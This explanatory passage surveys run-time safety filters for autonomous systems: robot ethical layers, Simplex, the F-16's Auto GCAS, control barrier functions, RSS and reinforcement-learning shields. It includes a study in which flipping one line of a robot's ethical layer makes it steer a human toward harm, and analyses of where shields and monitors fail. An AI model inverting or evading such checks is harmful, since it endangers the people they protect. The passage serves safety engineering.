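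The program had applied the doctrine correctly. Dennis and Fisher therefore recommend checking specific scenarios as well as the reasoning, for example by testing whether the home always evacuates people in a fire, whatever the time of day.

### Changing one line of the ethical layer

A filter that ranks actions by their effect on people can also be made to work against them. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, put two small humanoid robots in an arena with a right button and a wrong button. One robot played a human who did not know which was which. The other, an assistant, had this information and an "ethical layer" similar to the consequence engine. About once a second, the layer predicted the results of five actions: doing nothing, walking to either button, and pointing at either button.

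The layer scored each predicted result for the human with the formula

q_h = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25))),

where d is the human's final distance from the wrong button. A human who ends up at the wrong button (d = 0) scores about 0.08, while one who ends up a metre away from it (d = 1) scores almost 1. The same formula gives a score for the assistant, q_e. The layer enforced the action with the highest value, provided that the best and worst values differed by more than 0.2.

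Vanderelst and Winfield then changed the single line of code that sets this value:

| Value of an action | Behaviour of the assistant |
|---|---|
| q_h | Points to the right button if the human heads for the wrong one |
| q_e | Goes to the right button itself, whatever the human does |
| −q_h | Points to the wrong button if the human heads for the right one |

The minus sign in the last version turns scores of 0.08 and 1 into −0.08 and −1, so the best action is now the one that leads the human to the wrong button. The assistant needed no new abilities to do this, because it could already predict and influence what the human would do.

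Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that engineering cannot prevent such misuse and that legislation is needed. They consider making robots confirm their rules with a secure server, but doubt that this would deter a determined designer. Nallur warns that even a typing error could reverse the priorities of a similar robot from the same researchers.

The risk is greatest for filters that choose actions themselves. Deleting the rules from a filter that can only block lets harmful proposals through, but the planner still has to generate them. The altered ethical layer produces the harmful action itself.

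### When every option breaks a rule

When no action meets every requirement, one solution is to rank the requirements. In Arkin's governor, prohibitions always override obligations, so the drone must not bomb a hospital to carry out an order to attack a convoy. Dennis and Fisher describe ETHAN, a program for unmanned aircraft that ranks plans by the principles they violate, such as avoiding collisions and following the rules of the air. Model checking confirmed that ETHAN chose a plan that violated a principle only if all the other plans were worse.

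Ranking the rules does not help when a single rule requires several actions that cannot all be done. Jones, Wray and Laird (2025), in *Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints*, simulated an autonomous naval ship with a duty to stop pirate attacks. Pirates attacked four merchant ships at once, and the naval ship could protect only one. The researchers compared three ways to choose: the nearest merchant ship, the one with the highest ransom value, or the one where intervening would save the most ransom on average, given the chance of arriving in time. The third method worked best over 1,000 simulated runs.

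But weighing requirements against each other can also give answers that people would reject. In another scenario, the ship has urgent orders to return to port when it discovers that a sailor has fallen overboard. A policy that weighed the rescue against the order sometimes returned to port after spotting the sailor, despite a widely held norm that rescue becomes a duty at that point. Jones and colleagues found that the ship performed almost as well under a policy of returning to port when fuel ran low, unless it had already spotted the sailor.

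From these and similar cases, they derive seven kinds of knowledge that an agent needs:

- its constraints, and how to treat a duty as a cost where necessary
- preferences that depend on details, such as whether it has spotted the sailor
- what its actions can achieve outside their usual use
- an up-to-date model of the situation
- how reliable its information is
- what kind of conflict it faces
- whether a given response would resolve the conflict

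The third item can remove a conflict. If the ship must choose between stopping pirates and inspecting a drifting object, it can send a small aerial drone to mark the object with a beacon, then inspect the object after dealing with the pirates. Jones and colleagues compared ten earlier approaches with their list and found that none met every requirement. They chose the scenarios and judged the outcomes themselves, without studying what other people would decide. They do not claim the list is complete.

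An agent may also be able to wait until a conflict passes. Ferrando and Cardoso's *Reliable Intention Selection in BDI Agents with Recovery Shields* (2025) applies this idea to agents programmed with explicit beliefs, goals and plans. When a plan violates a requirement, their filter suspends the plan instead of cancelling it, and a component called a recovery shield determines when the plan may continue.

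In one example, an assistant plans to book a dentist's appointment for 15:00, and the requirement is that this time must not become blocked while the plan is running. The user then decides to go to the cinema and blocks the time, so the filter suspends the plan. To set a condition for resuming, the program finds the first event that violated the requirement. It then waits until that event and every event recorded between it and the suspension have been reversed. Here, the time must become free again. When the cinema trip falls through, the user unblocks the time and the plan continues. The filter also checks what happened during the wait and can suspend the plan again if there is a new problem.

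Strictly speaking, the mechanism enforces something closer to "the plan does not advance while the time is blocked" than the original requirement, "the time never becomes blocked". The original requirement is a safety property, so unblocking the time later cannot repair a violation.

The mechanism also has practical limits. Ferrando and Cardoso apply it to changes in beliefs and goals rather than to actions in the outside world, which are often irreversible. For example, the assistant starts its plan by sending the dentist a request, and suspending the plan afterwards does not recall the message. The mechanism also assumes that the agent can observe every relevant event. There may be no suitable condition for resuming the plan, and the agent must be able to wait safely. In the pirate scenario, attacks last at most 30 minutes, so a ship that suspended its plan until the conflict passed would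 protect none of the merchant ships.

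## Aircraft and cars: verified backup manoeuvres and barrier functions

An aircraft in a dive cannot suspend its plan and resume it later, as a software assistant can. Control engineers therefore give such machines a fallback that they have verified in advance, such as an emergency stop or a pull-up. The filter must then keep the machine out of any state in which the fallback would come too late.

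### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha and colleagues developed a widely used design of this kind, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes its three parts. An unverified high-performance controller normally operates the machine. A simpler high-assurance controller can keep the machine safe, though it may perform less well. A decision module switches to the high-assurance controller when the first controller's actions may become unsafe, and switches back once the machine is safe and stable. These parts serve as the planner, the fallback and the filter's check, respectively.

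*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes one way to decide when to switch from the planner to the fallback. The decision module checks whether the machine would stay safe if the planner kept control for one more interval and the fallback then took over permanently. If so, the planner's command goes through. Otherwise the fallback takes over immediately, which is safe because the previous check confirmed that the fallback would work from the current state.

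Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a fixed obstacle, and its planner proposes to keep that speed. The fallback brakes at 5 m/s², so the car needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. The decision module checks every 0.1 seconds, and the car travels 2 metres between checks.

| Distance to obstacle now | Distance after one more interval | At least 40 m left? | Next in control |
|---|---|---|---|
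| 45 m | 43 m | yes | planner |
| 43 m | 41 m | yes | planner |
| 41 m | 39 m | no | fallback |

The fallback takes over at 41 metres and stops the car 1 metre from the obstacle. If the decision module had checked only the current distance, it would have let the planner continue at 41 metres, and by the next check the car could no longer have stopped in time.

The fallback has to keep the machine safe indefinitely, but a computer can simulate only a limited time. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial on filters that check a machine's commands while it operates, explains that the simulated manoeuvre must therefore end in a state that engineers already know to be safe. For example, a car can stop in a safe place, and an aeroplane that cannot stop in mid-air can circle at a safe height.

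The simulation checks the path only at separate points, so it could miss a violation between them, and its predictions become less accurate as the manoeuvre gets longer. Engineers can instead calculate the safe set before the machine operates, which makes each check faster. But Hobbs and colleagues point out that this calculation may be impractical for complex machines, and that the calculated set often leaves out many safe states.

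Like other filters, Simplex removes the need to prove that the planner is safe, which can be very difficult. Hobbs and colleagues cite a commercial aviation standard under which the probability of certain failures must be no more than one in a billion. If that means one failure per billion flight hours, showing it with 95 per cent confidence through testing alone would take about 3 billion hours without a failure. The tutorial still advises having some confidence in the planner, because run-time checks are meant to add to that confidence, not replace it.

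The guarantee also requires the fallback and the decision module to run in every control cycle. According to *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance*, the original Simplex design protects a machine only from faults in the planner. If an operating system crash also stops the fallback, the machine loses its protection.

Some of the most capable fallbacks are hard to verify. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces advance verification of the fallback with checks during operation. The fallback proposes a sequence of commands, and the system relies on it only if it passes a safety check. If a new sequence fails, the machine can continue with the last one that passed. In one case study, neural networks controlling groups of F-16 aircraft sometimes issued unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions.

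### The F-16's automatic pull-up

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, applies the same idea to a fighter aircraft, with a pilot in place of the planner. The system takes over if the aircraft is about to hit the ground. Hobbs and Li (2023) note in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* that it uses no machine learning.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is designed to prevent crashes in which a pilot flies an undamaged aircraft into the ground, for instance after passing out in a tight turn or losing track of which way is up. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes cause 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths. The company developed the system with the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) and NASA, and the US Air Force began using it in 2014.

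While the pilot flies, the computer repeatedly uses the aircraft's position, motion and performance to predict the path it would follow in a recovery. In every recovery, the aircraft rolls until its wings are level, then pulls up at 5 g, five times the acceleration of gravity. The computer compares the predicted path with a digital map of the terrain ahead and starts the recovery if waiting any longer would leave too little room to clear the ground.

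The system can wait longer before starting a stronger pull-up, because the aircraft loses less altitude during the recovery. The U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2021) on a crash in Michigan gives figures for an F-16 descending at 45 degrees and 550 knots with its wings level, engine at idle and speed brakes open. The aircraft would lose about 2,000 feet in a 7 g pull-up and 3,500 to 4,000 feet in a 4 g pull-up.

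Hobbs and Li list the designers' priorities as "do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions", in that order. Preventing collisions comes last because fighter pilots often dive towards the ground or fly close to it on purpose, and a system that pulled up too early could spoil a mission. The system therefore waits until after a pilot would normally have acted, and pilots can override it.

This restraint reduces the safety margin somewhat, but a more cautious system might protect fewer people because pilots might switch it off. In a study of pilots' trust in the system, one pilot indicated that a single mistake would probably lead pilots to do so.

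Hobbs and colleagues describe a rescue over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot passed out while turning at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. The student could not respond to the cockpit's pull-up warning or to an instructor in another aircraft, who was shouting the same instruction over the radio. Auto GCAS levelled the wings and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

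Popular Science reports two more rescues of unconscious pilots, both over a Nevada test range. The system took over at about 2,600 feet above the ground in one case and about 4,000 feet in the other. Both pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped complete the recovery. The Air Force Safety Center credited the system with saving their lives.

The latest public count is at least 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division gave these figures in December 2026 when announcing that Israel would install the system on its own F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Hobbs and Li had already given the same totals in 2023, so the count may be out of date.

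A count of rescues does not show how often the system failed to act or acted when it should not have. Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* reports 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 test flights without a failure. If those recoveries were independent trials, they would show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate was below about 1 in 560. This is strong evidence for the conditions the test pilots flew in, but it falls far short of showing a failure rate of one in a billion. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of the crashes it targets.

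Some F-16s have crashed without the protection of the automatic system. One night in December 2020, a pilot over Michigan lost orientation in cloud and dived into a forest. The aircraft had only a warning function, which compares the aircraft's height with the height it would lose in a 4 g pull-up, plus a buffer. This function relied on a radar altimeter on the underside of the aircraft, which could not measure height at such steep angles. The U.S. Air Force investigators concluded that the pilot would have received no warning.

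An aircraft that crashed in South Korea in 2023 had Auto GCAS but lost it to an electrical fault. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the fault began 11 seconds after take-off and, in less than 30 seconds, disabled the navigation system, Auto GCAS and other essential equipment. The filter therefore stopped running when the pilot might have needed it. The operating system crash in the Simplex example also stopped the filter.

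Auto GCAS also does not prevent mid-air collisions, since its terrain map does not show other aircraft. According to AFRL, these collisions account for about 24 per cent of F-16 losses. AFRL has flight-tested a system designed to prevent both ground and mid-air collisions, but reported that the system could not enter service without a suitable data link for aircraft to exchange positions.

### Control barrier functions

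Simplex leaves the planner's commands unchanged until it takes over completely. This suits an aircraft's emergency pull-up, but passengers would dislike a car that waited until the last moment to brake for every queue of traffic and then braked as hard as it could. With a control barrier function, a filter can instead correct the planner's commands gradually.

The function, h, turns the machine's current state into a number. It is positive inside the safe set, zero at the edge and negative outside. The filter permits a command only if it satisfies

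dh/dt ≥ −γh,

where dh/dt is the rate of change of h and γ is a positive constant that engineers choose. Far from the edge, h is large and may fall quickly. As the machine gets closer to the edge, h must fall more slowly, and at the edge it must not fall at all.

If h always falls as fast as the condition allows, then h(t) = h(0)e^(−γt), which approaches zero but never reaches it. Any other motion that satisfies the condition keeps h at or above this curve, so a machine that starts with a positive h stays inside the safe set for as long as the condition holds.

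If the planner's command breaks the condition, the filter looks for the nearest command that satisfies it. Writing u for the command it sends and u_p for the one the planner proposed, it solves this problem:

minimise (u − u_p)², subject to dh/dt ≥ −γh and the machine's physical limits.

When the planner issues several commands at once, such as steering and acceleration, the filter minimises the sum of the squared changes to them. For many vehicles dh/dt is a linear function of the command, so the problem is a quadratic programme, which computers solve quickly. This is the projection design described earlier. Hobbs and colleagues note that it makes smooth changes and alters the planner's commands as little as possible.

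#### The braking car

Take the same car, travelling at v = 20 m/s with d = 45 m to the obstacle. Engineers assume that it can brake at b = 5 m/s² and choose

h = d − v²/(2b).

This is the distance left over if the car brakes fully from now on. Here it is 45 − 40 = 5 metres.

To apply the condition, the filter needs the rate of change of h. The distance d shrinks at a rate v, and the speed changes at a rate a, the car's acceleration. So

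dh/dt = −v − va/b.

Substituting this into the condition and solving for a gives

a ≤ −b + γbh/v.

With γ = 1, the limit is −5 + (1 × 5 × 5)/20 = −3.75 m/s². If the planner proposes an acceleration of 0, the filter changes it to −3.75, the nearest value that satisfies the condition. If the planner proposes braking at 4 m/s², the filter changes nothing.

The table shows the limit at other distances for a car travelling at 20 m/s:

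| Distance to obstacle | h | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 20 m | 0 m/s² |
| 50 m | 10 m | −2.5 m/s² |
| 45 m | 5 m | −3.75 m/s² |
| 41 m | 1 m | −4.75 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 m | −5 m/s² |

Under the barrier filter, the car can hold its speed at 60 metres but must brake fully at 40. The Simplex car could hold its speed until 41 metres. A larger γ makes the barrier filter intervene later too. With γ = 4, the car could still hold its speed at 45 metres but would have to brake much more sharply soon afterwards.

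The choice of h also matters. If h were the distance alone, h = d, its rate of change would be −v, which does not depend on the acceleration, so no braking command could make an unsafe speed satisfy the condition at that moment. Using the stopping distance avoids this problem, because braking at b always satisfies the condition when h is zero or more.

For this car, h follows from a school physics formula. Finding a suitable function for a more complex machine is usually difficult. Hobbs and colleagues describe a method that finds one automatically if polynomials describe the machine's motion, but it requires a moderate to large amount of computation.

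#### A wet road

Now suppose the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s². It needs 20² / (2 × 4) = 50 metres to stop, but the obstacle is 45 metres away. The filter still calculates h = 5 because it assumes braking of 5 m/s². At 4 m/s², h would be −5, so the car is already outside the safe set.

No command can now prevent the collision. Even if the car brakes as hard as the road allows, it will reach the obstacle at √(20² − 2 × 4 × 45) ≈ 6.3 m/s, or about 23 km/h. The proof that h stays positive is correct, but it assumes more grip than the car has.

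Engineers could set b to 4 from the start, though this would cause more false blocks on a dry road. The filter would then slow the car earlier and keep it at least 50 metres from an obstacle at this speed. But if ice reduced braking to 2 m/s², the car would need 100 metres to stop, and a filter designed for 4 m/s² would fail as well.

### A safe distance from a moving car

Most obstacles on a motorway are other cars, which may brake suddenly. Traffic law often requires drivers to keep a safe distance without defining it in metres. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed a set of definitions called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS).

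For a car following another in the same lane, RSS considers a bad case. The front car brakes as hard as the model allows. The rear car takes a moment to respond, during which it may still be accelerating, and then brakes less hard than the front car. The rear car must have enough room to stop without a collision even then. The minimum distance is

d_min = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_r) − v_f²/(2b_f),

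or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, and a is its highest acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at b_r or more, and the front car never brakes harder than b_f.

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it responds. The next is its braking distance from the speed it has reached by then. The last is the front car's braking distance, which the formula subtracts because the front car also moves forward while it stops. If the front car is stationary and the rear car responds instantly, the formula reduces to v_r²/(2b_r), the stopping distance from the barrier function example.

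Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s. The rear car responds in 0.5 seconds, may accelerate at 2 m/s² until then, and brakes at 5 m/s². The front car can brake at up to 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.25 metres before it brakes and 44.1 metres while braking. The front car covers 25 metres, so the minimum distance between them is about 29 metres.

If the distance falls below the minimum, RSS requires the rear car to respond within time ρ and then brake at b_r or more until the distance is safe again. RSS has similar formulas for the distance between cars side by side, and rules for right of way and limited visibility.

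The formula depends on an assumption about how hard the front car brakes, which the rear car cannot control. If the front car hits a stationary lorry and stops almost at once, it no longer covers its 25 metres of braking distance, and the rear car would need a gap of about 54 metres instead of 29. Engineers could require 54 metres at all times, but other drivers would often move into such a large gap, and the car would have to drop back each time.

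Other situations need further assumptions. Two cars approaching each other on a narrow road may avoid a crash only if both brake. A car driving alongside another relies on the other driver not to swerve into it faster than the model allows. Near parked cars, it must assume a limit on how fast a pedestrian might run out from between them.

RSS therefore aims to ensure only that a car never causes a collision, under a definition of blame that its designers chose. A car that follows RSS can still be hit from behind while waiting at a red light. If every road user followed the rules and the assumed limits were right, there would be no collisions. Someone has to choose those limits, and a company that assumes other drivers brake more gently can make its cars follow more closely while still meeting the formula.

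### Learned drivers and formal traffic rules

A car can also learn to drive through reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error process that rewards good results and penalises bad ones. Krasowski's 2024 dissertation at the Technical University of Munich, *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, combines reinforcement learning with filters that check each decision. Krasowski argues that verifying a learned driver in advance would require working out every traffic situation it might meet and repeating the proof after each update, whereas a filter only has to verify the current situation.

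The filter must allow for what other road users might do next. Krasowski mainly uses reachability analysis, which calculates all the states a system could reach. Suppose another car is travelling at 20 m/s and can brake or accelerate at up to 4 m/s². After one second, it could be anywhere between 18 and 22 metres further along. After three seconds, the range is 42 to 78 metres. A filter that keeps the learned car out of the whole range can guarantee the two will not collide, as long as the other driver stays within the assumed limits.

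This caution makes the car slower. Krasowski gives the example of a vehicle that must reach a goal while another crosses its path. A planner that is only penalised for collisions may clip the other vehicle, while one with a hard guarantee slows down to let it pass and reaches the goal later.

Traffic rules are harder to formalise than collision avoidance because they depend on context and often have exceptions. Engineers write them in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order and timing of events. A rule about safe distance might begin as "whenever there is a car ahead in the same lane, the distance to it is at least d_min". But another driver could cut in and make the learned car break this rule, which no filter on the learned car could prevent.

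A better version adds the exception "unless that car cut in during the last three seconds". The filter cannot control whether another car cuts in, but the exception gives it three seconds to restore the distance by slowing its own car. Three seconds may not be enough if the other car cuts in very close and brakes.

Krasowski tested filters in simulated driving and ship navigation, and on physical hardware. The methods with hard guarantees met their safety requirements during and after training, under the assumptions of their models. The learned planners usually improved at least as fast as planners that received safety information only through rewards. The hardware tests showed that the checks could run in real time.

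The evidence is stronger for collision avoidance on roads than for compliance with road traffic law. Krasowski's studies of lane changing and urban driving concern collision avoidance, while the study of provable compliance with traffic rules concerns ships on the open sea. Ships also have formal right-of-way rules, but they usually have more room to manoeuvre than cars and don't have to avoid pedestrians.

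## Shields for agents that learn by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a numerical reward after each action and gradually adjusts its policy, the rule that selects its actions, to collect more reward. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* explains that the agent has to balance exploitation (using the best actions it knows) against exploration (trying other actions to gather information).

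Exploration is risky because the agent learns that an action is harmful by taking it. This is acceptable in a simulator, where a car can crash thousands of times without hurting anyone, but not on a real road. A shield blocks the harmful actions and lets the agent explore the rest. It matters most early in training, when the agent has learned the least.

### From a requirement to a shield

Alshiekh and colleagues build the shield before training begins. In the full version of their water tank example, the agent controls the inlet valve of a hot-water tank. The energy needed to heat the water depends on the water level, and the agent has to learn which levels need little energy. The shield has to keep the tank from ever overflowing or running dry, and keep the valve from wearing out by switching too often.

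The method starts with a requirement that people write in temporal logic, although some other filters learn their requirements from text or examples. In this notation, G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step". The rule that the valve must stay open for at least three seconds after opening becomes

G((closed ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open)).

In words, whenever the valve is closed now and open one second later, it must also be open two and three seconds later. A program translates the formula into an automaton much like Schneider's. The automaton tracks how much longer the valve has to stay open and enters an error state if the valve closes too early.

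The engineers also supply an abstraction, a simplified model of the environment that lists what could happen next but not how likely each outcome is. In the tank's abstraction, 1 to 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and up to 1 litre flows out.

The algorithm then combines the automaton with the abstraction. A state of the combined model might be "60 litres in the tank, and the valve must stay open for two more seconds". The algorithm treats this model as a game in which the agent chooses the valve setting and the environment chooses how the water level changes. The environment wins if the requirement is ever violated. A shield that works against the worst changes the environment can choose also works when the water level changes normally.

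The algorithm then finds the safe set as in the corridor example, by repeatedly deleting states from which the environment can force a violation. The full tank example produces a game with 602 states, and the program built the shield in less than a second.

### Six levels by hand

A smaller tank, whose water level must stay between 1 and 6, shows how the deletion works. Each second, the level stays the same or falls by 1 if the valve is closed, and stays the same or rises by 1 if the valve is open. Each opening lasts exactly three seconds, after which the agent can choose again.

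The level alone is not enough to describe the situation, because a tank at level 5 is safe if the agent can keep the valve closed but not if the valve has to stay open for two more seconds. There are therefore three versions of each level, and 18 states in all:

| Level | Agent can choose | Valve must stay open 1 more second | Valve must stay open 2 more seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | keep | delete in round 1 | delete in round 1 |
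| 5 | keep | keep | delete in round 2 |
| 4 | keep | keep | keep |
| 3 | keep | keep | keep |
| 2 | keep | keep | keep |
| 1 | keep | keep | keep |

In round 1, we delete the two states at level 6 in which the valve must stay open, because the water could rise to 7 in the next second. In round 2, we look for states from which the environment can force the game into a deleted state. We delete the state at level 5 with two seconds to go, because the water could rise to level 6 with one second to go, a state we deleted in round 1.

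In round 3, we find nothing more to delete. Opening the valve at level 4 could lead to the state we deleted in round 2, but the agent can keep the valve closed instead. The other 15 states form the safe set, and the shield permits the actions that are certain to stay inside it:

| Level when the agent can choose | Permitted actions |
|---|---|
| 4, 5 or 6 | keep the valve closed |
| 2 or 3 | either |
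| 1 | open the valve |

If the tank had only three levels, the deletion would remove every state. At level 1, keeping the valve closed could let the tank run dry and opening it could raise the water to 4, so we would delete level 1. Keeping the valve closed at level 2 could lead to level 1, so we would delete level 2, and then level 3 for the same reason. An empty safe set means no shield can enforce the requirement, so the engineers would have to change the tank, the valve or the requirement.

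### The guarantee and its assumptions

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the agent never violates the requirement while the shield is running, and that the shield always leaves at least one action available. Both guarantees hold from the first step of training, even if the planner never learns anything useful. They also prove that the shield blocks an action only if, under the abstraction, that action could lead to a violation that later choices might be unable to prevent.

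Both results depend on the abstraction. If a faulty valve let the water rise by 2 levels a second, opening it at level 3 could bring the water to 9. The algorithm counts it as a win for the agent when the environment does something the abstraction rules out. This is reasonable for building the shield, since nobody can plan for events outside the model, but the guarantee ends at the first such event.

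A further assumption, which concerns learning rather than safety, is that the planner receives the shield's state as well as the environment's. At level 3, for example, the planner needs to know whether the valve must stay open, because this can change the result of the same proposal. With this information, the shield and the environment together behave like an ordinary learning environment, so algorithms that converge on a good policy without a shield still do so with one.

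### Before or after the planner's choice

The shield can mask forbidden actions before the planner chooses, or replace a forbidden choice afterward. With replacement, the learning algorithm can treat the blocked proposal in two ways. Suppose the planner proposes opening the valve, the shield keeps it closed, and the agent receives a reward. The algorithm could penalize the proposal, which teaches the planner to avoid it without the valve being opened. Or it could credit the proposal with the reward that the replacement earned, in which case the planner may keep proposing forbidden actions because they appear to work. Either way, Alshiekh and colleagues advise keeping the shield after training, since even a penalty does not guarantee that the final policy is free of forbidden actions.

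Later experiments support this advice. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play a two-player version of the computer game Snake, in which each player steers a growing snake and must avoid collisions. They then had each agent play 1,000 games without a shield. An agent trained without a shield won 870, while one trained with a shield won 698. Penalising blocked proposals during training raised the latter figure to 776. With the shield on during the test games, all the agents won more than 900.

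The shielded agent had never crashed during training, so it had little reason to learn to avoid crashes. A company that trained a robot with a shield and then removed the shield to save computing time could end up with a less safe robot than if it had trained it without one.

### Effects on violations and learning speed

Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields in four simulated settings:

| Setting | Requirement | Result with a shield |
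|---|---|---|
| Robot on a grid | Do not hit walls or a moving opponent; do not stay on a bomb for more than two steps | No penalties for violations, and usually faster learning |
| Car driving round a block | Do not hit a wall | No crashes, and faster learning |
| Submarine in the video game Seaquest | Surface before oxygen runs out; do not surface without divers while oxygen is sufficient | No violations, and about the same score |
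| Water tank | Keep the level and the valve timing within limits | Best policy found much sooner |

The car that learned without a shield was still crashing at the end of the simulation. It had to learn about the walls from penalties, whereas the shield used a simple input, namely which walls were less than 60 pixels away.

A shield can speed up learning because the agent learns from blocked proposals as well as the actions it takes. If the agent submits a ranked list of three actions and the shield rejects them all, the agent can update its estimates for four actions in one step: the three blocked and the one taken. On the larger grid, only an agent that submitted ranked lists and received no penalties for blocked proposals found the shortest route. The other shielded agents were safe but learned a longer route.

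These results show that a shield doesn't have to slow learning, at least in small simulations. They provide little evidence about what happens when the abstraction is wrong, because the grid abstractions matched their environments exactly.

### Shields that allow some risk

A shield that blocks every action with any chance of causing a violation may leave the agent with no actions to choose from. On an icy road, for instance, even braking gently might cause a skid. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018), Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues therefore proposed a shield that blocks an action only if its risk is too high.

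This shield needs a Markov decision process, a model that gives the probability of each possible next state for every state and action. A program uses it to calculate the risk of an action, which is the probability of a violation if the agent takes that action and then makes the safest possible choices. The shield permits an action a if

δ × risk(a) ≤ risk of the safest available action,

where δ is a number between 0 and 1 that engineers choose. If the safest action has a risk of 1 per cent and δ is 0.5, the shield permits actions with a risk of up to 2 per cent. With δ = 1 it permits only the safest actions, and with δ = 0 it permits everything. The safest action always passes, so the agent is never left without a choice. Engineers can also set a fixed limit, such as 2 per cent, and fall back on the safest action when nothing meets it.

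Jansen and colleagues tried the idea on Pac-Man, a game in which ghosts chase the player through a maze as it collects dots. They learned how ghosts behave by watching them in small mazes, and their shield looked ten steps ahead. During training in a small maze with one ghost, the agent won 84 per cent of its games with the shield and 4 per cent without it. With three ghosts, it won only 7 per cent with the shield and 1 per cent without it. With four ghosts in a much larger maze, it won no games either way, although its score improved with the shield. Several ghosts can slowly surround the player, and by the time the danger is ten steps away, there may be no way out.

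### How small risks add up

A limit on the risk of each action does not limit the risk of a whole run. Suppose the shield permits actions with a risk of up to 0.001, and at each of 1,000 steps the planner takes an action with exactly that risk. If the risks are independent, the probability of at least one violation is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^1000 ≈ 0.63.

The agent therefore has a 63 per cent chance of violating the requirement, even though every action meets the limit. After 100 steps the chance is about 10 per cent, and after 10,000 steps a violation is almost certain. To keep the total over 1,000 steps below 1 per cent, the limit for each step would have to be about 0.00001. Many planners would take far less risk than the shield permits, but the shield does not require this.

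Jansen and colleagues acknowledge the problem. Their risk calculation assumes that the agent will make the safest choices from the next step onwards, but the shield then permits less safe ones. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that choosing a different threshold does not solve this in general. No shield can both keep the risk of every run within a limit and avoid interfering with every planner that respects that limit, unless the limit is zero or the model has a special structure.

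Their proof uses a small example in which a coin toss sends a robot into the left or the right room. Each room offers one harmless action and one that is certain to break the requirement. The highest acceptable risk is 50 per cent. A planner that chooses the harmful action in only one room, whether left or right, is acceptable because it enters that room half the time. A planner that chooses the harmful action in both rooms always breaks the requirement.

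Now the robot is in the left room and proposes the harmful action. The shield has no record of what the planner would have done in the right room. Blocking the action may interfere with an acceptable planner, but if the shield permits harmful actions in both rooms, the total risk can reach 100 per cent. A limit on risk, like a limit on average response time, applies to all the possible runs together, and a filter observes only one of them.

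A shield can still keep the total risk within the limit if it allows the planner less freedom. One design Heck and colleagues tested starts by permitting only the safest actions. When the planner proposes a riskier action, the shield blocks it but records the proposal and everything that led up to it. After the run, a program calculates whether permitting that action in the same circumstances would keep the total risk within the limit, even if the planner made the riskiest choices the shield allows. If so, the shield permits it in later runs.

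The table compares this design with a strict shield, which permits only the safest actions, and a threshold shield, which also permits slightly riskier actions. The planner in these tests pursued reward without regard for safety. Each entry gives the probability of a violation, followed by the share of the planner's actions that the shield permitted.

| Task | Risk limit | Strict shield | Threshold shield | Shield with a record of past steps |
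|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management | 1% | 0%; 77% | 48%; 100% | 1%; 79% |
| Drone delivery | 5% | 0%; 21% | 0.1%; 21% | 5%; 25% |
| Drone delivery | 20% | 0%; 21% | 24%; 100% | 16%; 54% |

The threshold shield was unpredictable. In the power management task it blocked nothing, and the risk was 48 times the limit. In the drone task with a 5 per cent limit, it was almost as restrictive as the strict shield. The shield with a record stayed within the limit every time, but sometimes allowed only a little more freedom.

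Another approach gives each step a share of a fixed risk budget. *RECREG* (2026) proves that if the risk budgets for all steps add up to no more than a limit ε, the probability of a violation in the whole run is at most ε. The proof assumes that the agent has a fallback policy that meets the limit from every starting state. For a total of 1 per cent, the first step might get 0.5 per cent, the next 0.25 per cent, and so on. The sum never exceeds 1 per cent however long the run lasts, but after a few dozen steps the remaining budget is close to zero.

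### Calculating risk just in time

Calculating the risk of every action in every state can take hours, and the agent may never visit most of those states. Könighofer and colleagues instead calculate risk while the agent is operating, and only for the decisions it is about to face. While a robot is driving down a corridor, for example, the shield can calculate the risk of each turn at the next junction.

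In Snake, the shield starts calculating when the snake enters a corridor. The calculation covers every place the opponent could be by the time the snake reaches the next crossing, and a fixed number of steps beyond it. When the opponent chooses a direction, the shield can update its results.

The time needed to look ahead grows exponentially with the number of steps. In 200 measured calculations, looking up to 17 steps ahead always took less than a second, while looking 20 steps ahead took up to about three seconds. With a shield that looked 15 steps ahead, a simple learning agent won 96 of 100 games, compared with 54 for an agent without a shield. The shielded agent never lost through a collision in training.

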